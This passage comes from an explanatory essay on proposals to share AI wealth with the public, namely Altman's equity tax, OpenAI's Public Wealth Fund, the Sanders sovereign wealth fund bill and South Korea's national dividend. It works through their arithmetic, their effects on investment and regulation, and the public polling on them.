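That comes to $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to his figure. About $8,500 would be in shares and $5,100 in cash. Without the doubling, each adult would get $6,800.

The 15 per cent fall looks too small. Suppose a plot brings in $5,000 a year after costs, and buyers want a 5 per cent return on top of any growth in its value, so they will pay $100,000 for it. If the government takes 2.5 per cent of the price every year, they will pay only about $66,700, because the tax is then about $1,700 and the remaining $3,300 is a 5 per cent return. A permanent tax would cut the price by a third. The same reasoning applies to shares, so the yearly payment would fall to about $10,700.

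For prices to fall by only 15 per cent, assets would have to yield about 14 per cent a year before any growth, far more than most shares or land do. Altman says prices would recover within a few years. They might if the economy grew quickly, but they would still be lower than without the tax. He would soften the loss by starting with a low rate and reaching 2.5 per cent only when the economy had grown by half, but prices would start to fall before the rate reached that level, as they would under a gradual version of George's tax.

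### Dilution and investment

A company could pay its tax without using cash by issuing new shares. This would dilute its existing owners, meaning that their percentage of the company would fall. They would hold 97.5 per cent of their original stake after one year, about 78 per cent after ten years (0.975^10) and about half after twenty-eight years. Citizens who kept their shares would be diluted too, although they would receive new ones each year.

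An owner whose share of a company shrinks can still get richer if the company grows fast enough. Altman therefore says that the tax must be much smaller than companies' average growth rate. But that limit protects owners better than it protects investment. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a project that earns 7 per cent a year, while investors can get 6 per cent elsewhere. Without the tax, the project is worth building. If the project adds $100 million to the company's value, the tax takes $2.5 million of shares a year and leaves investors with 4.5 per cent, so they put their money elsewhere.

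A land tax has no such effect because the supply of land is fixed, as George argued. Some of a company's value is also economic rent, for example when the company faces little competition, and taxing that part would do less harm. But a share price includes both rent and the return on useful investment, so Altman's tax takes the same percentage of each.

Altman worries more that the tax would encourage companies to pay shareholders instead of reinvesting than that it would drive companies abroad. If a company reinvests $1 billion and its value rises by that amount, it owes another $25 million of shares every year. If it pays the $1 billion to shareholders, the money no longer counts toward its market value, so this tax no longer applies to it.

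Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow, so the right tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. They find that governments could rely mainly on taxing consumption at an earlier stage, when AI has displaced workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces.

### Shares or cash

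Altman defended his plan in a seminar published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried about tax avoidance and administration. If the government taxed companies and land, he said, people would move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts.

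Altman replied that yachts do not grow in value the way companies do, and that he had accepted some unfairness in return for a tax the government could actually collect. He could have added that when an investor sells shares to buy gold, someone else buys them and the company still owes the tax. Gale's objection is stronger for new money, which may never be invested in a company, and for private businesses, which have no daily share price. Gale suggested taxing consumption instead. He had found that a value-added tax combined with a universal basic income could be more progressive than the income tax.

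Ben Garfinkel, one of O'Keefe's co-authors, asked why the government should hand out shares when it could tax capital and hand out money. Altman replied that if people got $3,000 in cash and Amazon's shares then rose by 25 per cent, they would resent Jeff Bezos for getting richer, but they would be pleased if they had been given an Amazon share instead. Gale thought the choice would matter little at first, but that people were more likely to save shares than cash, so more families might build up some wealth over ten or twenty years.

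The poorest families would have the most reason to sell their shares. Altman's ban covers future payments, not shares already received, so ownership could shift back to the rich between payments. Widespread ownership also gives voters a reason to oppose even useful rules if they would lower share prices. Altman acknowledges this risk and says that governments would need to balance share prices against the environment and human rights.

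### Contribution through work

Daniel Susskind, an economist who writes about automation, raised what he calls the contribution problem. People feel solidarity with one another partly because they believe everyone who can work is contributing. A basic income or a universal shareholding gives people money but no way to contribute or to show others that they do.

Altman agreed, and said that "universal basic meaning" might matter even more than income. He hoped people would make art and games, help their communities and take part in deciding what values AI should have. Gale pointed out that studies of basic income had found only small reductions in work, and suggested adding wage subsidies or guaranteed jobs.

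Gale's evidence addresses the fear that people would stop working when jobs are available. Those studies cannot show what would happen if AI removed the jobs, which is when Susskind's worry is greatest. An advocate of dividends could reply that nobody expects ordinary shareholders to work for their dividends. That reply defends the payment as something people own, but recipients might still feel useless or resent neighbours who seemed to contribute nothing.

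### National or global sharing

Jenny Xiao asked at the same seminar what would happen to poorer countries. Many had grown richer by offering cheap labour, and advanced AI could take that route away. Altman said the solution would eventually need to be global, and that the United States might test it first. He later guessed, with low confidence, that low-wage countries might benefit most from AI because it would make goods cheaper. Gale expected the gap to widen as resources flowed towards whichever countries were ahead.

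Altman's reasoning does not clearly support a payment to Americans alone. The people who make a piece of American land valuable mostly live or work near it, but an American technology company may have customers and suppliers worldwide. If citizens deserve a share because society helped create the company's value, many foreigners have the same claim.

Dividing the $3.4 trillion among the world's eight billion people would cut each payment from $13,600 per American adult to $425 per person. That would still be a large sum for the world's poorest people, but American voters would have to give up almost all of their own payment to provide it. A national government can compel companies to pay, but it answers only to its own voters. "The Windfall Clause" asks companies to sign voluntarily, which doesn't require voters' approval, but so far the companies have not signed.

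## The AI dividend plans of 2026

In 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars each, legislators took up the AI dividend. OpenAI proposed a public fund that AI companies would help set up. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company, and a senior South Korean official suggested paying citizens from the tax revenue the AI boom had brought in. By December, none of these plans appeared to have led to any payments.

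### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI published its plan in April as part of *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of proposals it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". It proposes a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI. In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI suggests that policymakers and AI companies decide together how to start the fund. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that use their products, and pay its returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says it worries that the gains may go mostly to "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

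Altman's 2021 plan would have forced companies to hand over shares every year, but in July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed donating 5 per cent of itself to the US government through such a fund. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases its figure on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of $42.6 billion each year, it would distribute $2.13 billion, or about $6 to each of 340 million Americans. OpenAI would have to be worth about 160 times as much for the same stake to pay each person $1,000 a year.

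Under the reported plan, Anthropic, Google and Meta would make similar gifts, but none of them had publicly agreed. President Trump likes the general idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on 5 June, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. His administration has already bought stakes in Intel and other companies. But Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that the administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold donated shares, unless it used a separate body linked to the government. OpenAI would also have to settle what voting rights the new shares carried, because its non-profit foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and legally controls it. No signed agreement appears to have followed.

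### The Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment for AI, advanced robots, or models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the company, which would halve every existing owner's percentage.

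The fund would receive the same proportion of every class of share. A founder who controlled 60 per cent of the votes through special shares would therefore drop to 30 per cent. The fund could block any decision that needed a majority, and it would often win because many other shareholders do not vote. It would also elect as many directors as its shares allowed.

Seven commissioners would run the fund, with no more than four from one party. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Their representatives on company boards could put those goals ahead of profit without legal liability.

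Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. The separation would prevent the government from acquiring half of a search engine or a shop along with an AI laboratory, but 90 days is very little time to divide a company whose products share staff, computers and customers.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. The same valuation also allows a rough estimate of what OpenAI's approach would yield if every company covered by the bill donated 5 per cent.

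| Shares in the fund | Value | Yearly payout at 5 per cent | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.13 billion | about $6 |
| 5 per cent of every company covered by the bill | $700 billion | $35 billion | about $103 |
| 50 per cent of every company covered by the bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,030 |

The bill does not guarantee anyone $1,030. Congress would have to approve the money each year, as Alaska's legislature does, and could spend it on health care, schools or housing instead. The bill also does not require the payments to be equal.

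Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Finding the cash

The fund could own $7 trillion of shares and still have little money to pay out. The bill prohibits any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from company dividends. Private investors would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. Many growing AI companies pay no dividend, because they spend their money on chips and data centres. If dividends came to 0.5 per cent of the companies' value, each American would get about $103.

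Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose proposal Sanders adopted, expect the fund to sell shares. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* they argue that its stake would be so large that it could sell regularly without losing influence over the companies. But if the fund sold shares to cover the whole 5 per cent payout, its stake in each company would shrink from half to about 30 per cent in ten years. The bill prevents Congress from forcing such sales, but it is less clear whether the commissioners could choose to make them.

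They could instead use their votes to demand higher dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest. And Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, which could reduce the profits that pay the dividend.

His office calls the tax "one-time", yet a company would owe it again whenever it issued more shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first tax, with the fund and private investors each owning half. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund must still own half, or $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, down from $50 billion. They would break even only if the data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

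A company could avoid this loss by borrowing or by using its profits, but young companies often have little profit and cannot borrow cheaply. Their investors would also know that the fund would take half of the company once its AI sales passed $200 million. The tax would therefore discourage new companies more than its description as a one-time payment suggests.

### South Korea's national dividend

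Kim Yong-beom, the policy chief in South Korea's presidential office, floated a "national dividend" in May 2026. He proposed to pay it from the tax revenue that the AI boom brought in beyond what the government had budgeted. Companies would keep all their shares. The Korean stock market fell by as much as 5.1 per cent during the day's trading, and the presidential office disavowed the idea, which did not become government policy.

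Investors had good reason to sell if they expected a new tax on companies, but spending the revenue from existing taxes would not in itself have cost them anything. A single day's fall also cannot show how much of the selling was due to Kim rather than other news.

His plan avoids most of the problems with the Sanders bill. Taxes are collected in cash, so nobody has to sell shares or value a private company, and the state gets no seat on any board. But the payment would be much less dependable. Every 10 trillion won of excess revenue would give each of about 52 million people roughly 190,000 won, and they would get nothing in a year without any. A finance ministry could also shrink the dividend by forecasting higher revenue, since less would then count as excess.

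### Who made the wealth

Sanders argues that AI belongs partly to the public because companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations, usually without permission or payment. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the models would be worthless without this material. Their argument is more specific than Paine's claim that people can grow rich only by living in society, because they identify something the companies took and used.

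But the models would also be worthless without chips, electricity or engineers, so being essential does not determine how much a supplier should get. Training on a book also leaves it available to everyone, unlike fencing a field. A critic could agree that the companies owe something but say they owe it to the people who wrote the books. Bearer-Friend and Polcz could answer, as Paine did about underpaid workers, that nobody can calculate each person's share and a common fund is the next best thing. That answer is reasonable for millions of short online comments but weaker for a novelist whose publisher can license her work.

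Training data also came from all over the world. The bill's findings state that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go only to people in America.

Taxpayers paid for much of the early research too, as O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out in their case for the Windfall Clause. The best reply is that governments publish such research for anyone to use, and recover some of the cost by taxing companies' profits. If the public wants more, it can attach conditions to future grants, much as Alaska wrote royalties into its leases. Claiming a share years later is harder to justify, because the companies invested under the old terms.

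A similar argument is that AI companies rely on power grids, roads and courts that the public built over generations. Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases, note in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026) that data centres already pay property tax. Loudoun County in Virginia was able to lower residents' taxes in 2025 partly because of its data centres. If companies do not cover their costs to the public, the obvious remedy is to charge them more for power or land, and their use of infrastructure alone gives little reason to take half their shares.

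The last argument concerns wages. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that investors value AI companies so highly because they expect AI to replace paid workers, which would move income from labour to shareholders. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* concludes that everyone needs to own some of the machines. Bunn and Muresiano reply that workers' share of national income has stayed roughly stable through a century of labour-saving inventions. They also note that American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025, and that about as many people left jobs.

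The historical record is a good reason not to assume that mass unemployment is coming, but it doesn't rule it out. Earlier machines left many tasks that only people could do, and AI may leave fewer. Still, lost wages are a stronger reason to help the people who lose them than to pay everyone equally. Someone who lost a $60,000 job would get the same $1,030 as a shareholder who had profited from the layoff.

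### Private companies and public oil

Alaska owned its oil before anyone pumped it, but private investors own the AI companies. In *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), a writer who publishes as Cameron objects to Sanders's use of the Alaska and Norway funds as precedents, because Silicon Valley companies are too unlike the industries behind those funds. Oil stays where it is while a government negotiates over it, whereas an AI company has to keep attracting researchers and investors, who can go elsewhere.

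The bill declares AI "a public resource" in an attempt to close the gap. This does not settle who made AI, but governments can tax things they do not own. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that shares are just another way to pay a tax. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds.

Unlike oyster shells, shares carry votes, and a court might also treat a law that takes half of a company at once differently. Even a lawful tax would show only that Congress may collect the money, not that the public already owned a share of the companies.

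### Owning and regulating

A government that owns part of a company earns less when it regulates that company strictly. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict over OpenAI's offer. The incentive to regulate leniently would be far larger under Sanders's plan. If a safety rule cut the value of AI shares by 10 per cent, the yearly payment would fall by about $103 per person, and voters might blame the rule. Cheques from AI companies could lead Americans to protect the companies, much as Jay Hammond hoped Alaskans would protect their fund.

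Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, fears that a government with a stake in AI companies would have a reason never to let them fail. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake for that reason, to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit.

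Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. It also forbids commissioners to own AI shares or to work for an AI company for five years after leaving. These rules would limit personal corruption, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money, and would be under pressure to do so if the dividend depended on it.

Supporters also see ownership as a means of control. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. A government representative on the board may learn about a dangerous product before a regulator does, and can vote against it. Sanders's plan has this advantage only because its shares carry votes. Non-voting shares would give the government the same financial reason to regulate the company leniently, but no new power over it.

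Owning half of every competitor is a further problem, because the fund would lose money on one company whenever another took its customers. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* criticises the bill for its effect on competition. The bill forbids the commissioners from using their votes to coordinate rivals, but managers would still know that their largest shareholder had little to gain from a price war.

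### If share prices fall

Futurism objects that OpenAI's plan would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, has a similar concern. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), he describes AI companies as "cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects" and asks what would happen if their shares fell.

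Sanders's office answers that the companies would bear the losses. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, so a crash could not leave it with less than it started with. But a crash could still hurt families who had come to rely on the payment, and hospitals if Congress had used the money to run them.

Averaging the fund's value over more years would make payments fall less after a loss. The bill sets each year's payout at 5 per cent of the fund's average value in that year, whereas Alaska averages over five years. If the fund lost half its value and stayed there for a year, Sanders's formula would cut the payment from $1,030 to about $515. Averaging that year with the previous four would cut it only to about $930. OpenAI's suggestion of investing beyond AI companies would also reduce the risk of such a loss, though a fund that held only donated shares would first have to sell some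 of them.

### Gifts and favours

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary donations "another form of corruption". They suspect that companies would give shares in return for weaker regulation, and that the public might never learn what the president had promised. They also expect private deals to produce non-voting shares, or revenue-sharing contracts that a later administration could cancel. A law would at least apply the same terms to every company.

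They give no direct evidence of a bargain between Trump and OpenAI, and a company may have honest reasons to share its wealth. But whatever OpenAI's motives, a president who can relax a rule for one company and accept its shares has an opportunity to trade one for the other. Congress could reduce the risk by setting up the fund itself, publishing the terms of every gift, and keeping the people who negotiate gifts away from decisions about regulation. Donations would still be small if companies could choose how much to give.

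### Whether existing taxes are enough

Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation doubt that AI needs its own tax. If AI companies become very profitable, they will owe more tax on their profits, and their investors will owe tax on their gains when they sell. Kim's proposal relied on the same principle. Bunn and Muresiano would put any extra revenue towards "prudent ends", at a time when federal deficits are already high.

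Their argument does not cover gains on shares that are never sold. An American investor can hold shares for life and leave them to heirs, who generally owe no income tax on the rise in value before the investor's death. An equity tax reaches that wealth immediately. Congress could also change the inheritance rule. That change would apply to every industry and would not require the government to own companies.

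Bunn and Muresiano also warn against special funds for people harmed by AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, reached few of the people it was meant to help, partly because it is hard to prove why someone lost a job. This is a strong argument against compensation for AI layoffs, but it favours a dividend, which people can receive without proving a loss.

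### Public opinion

In June 2026 the research firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults about a plan to require large AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned sovereign wealth fund. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69 per cent supported it. Support was 64 per cent when the question named Sanders as a backer, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026).

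People may approve of one proposal and still prefer another when they see a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate poll in which 1,000 adults could select any of seven policies. A tax on AI companies and data centres to pay all Americans a dividend was the most popular choice, but only 39.9 per cent selected it.
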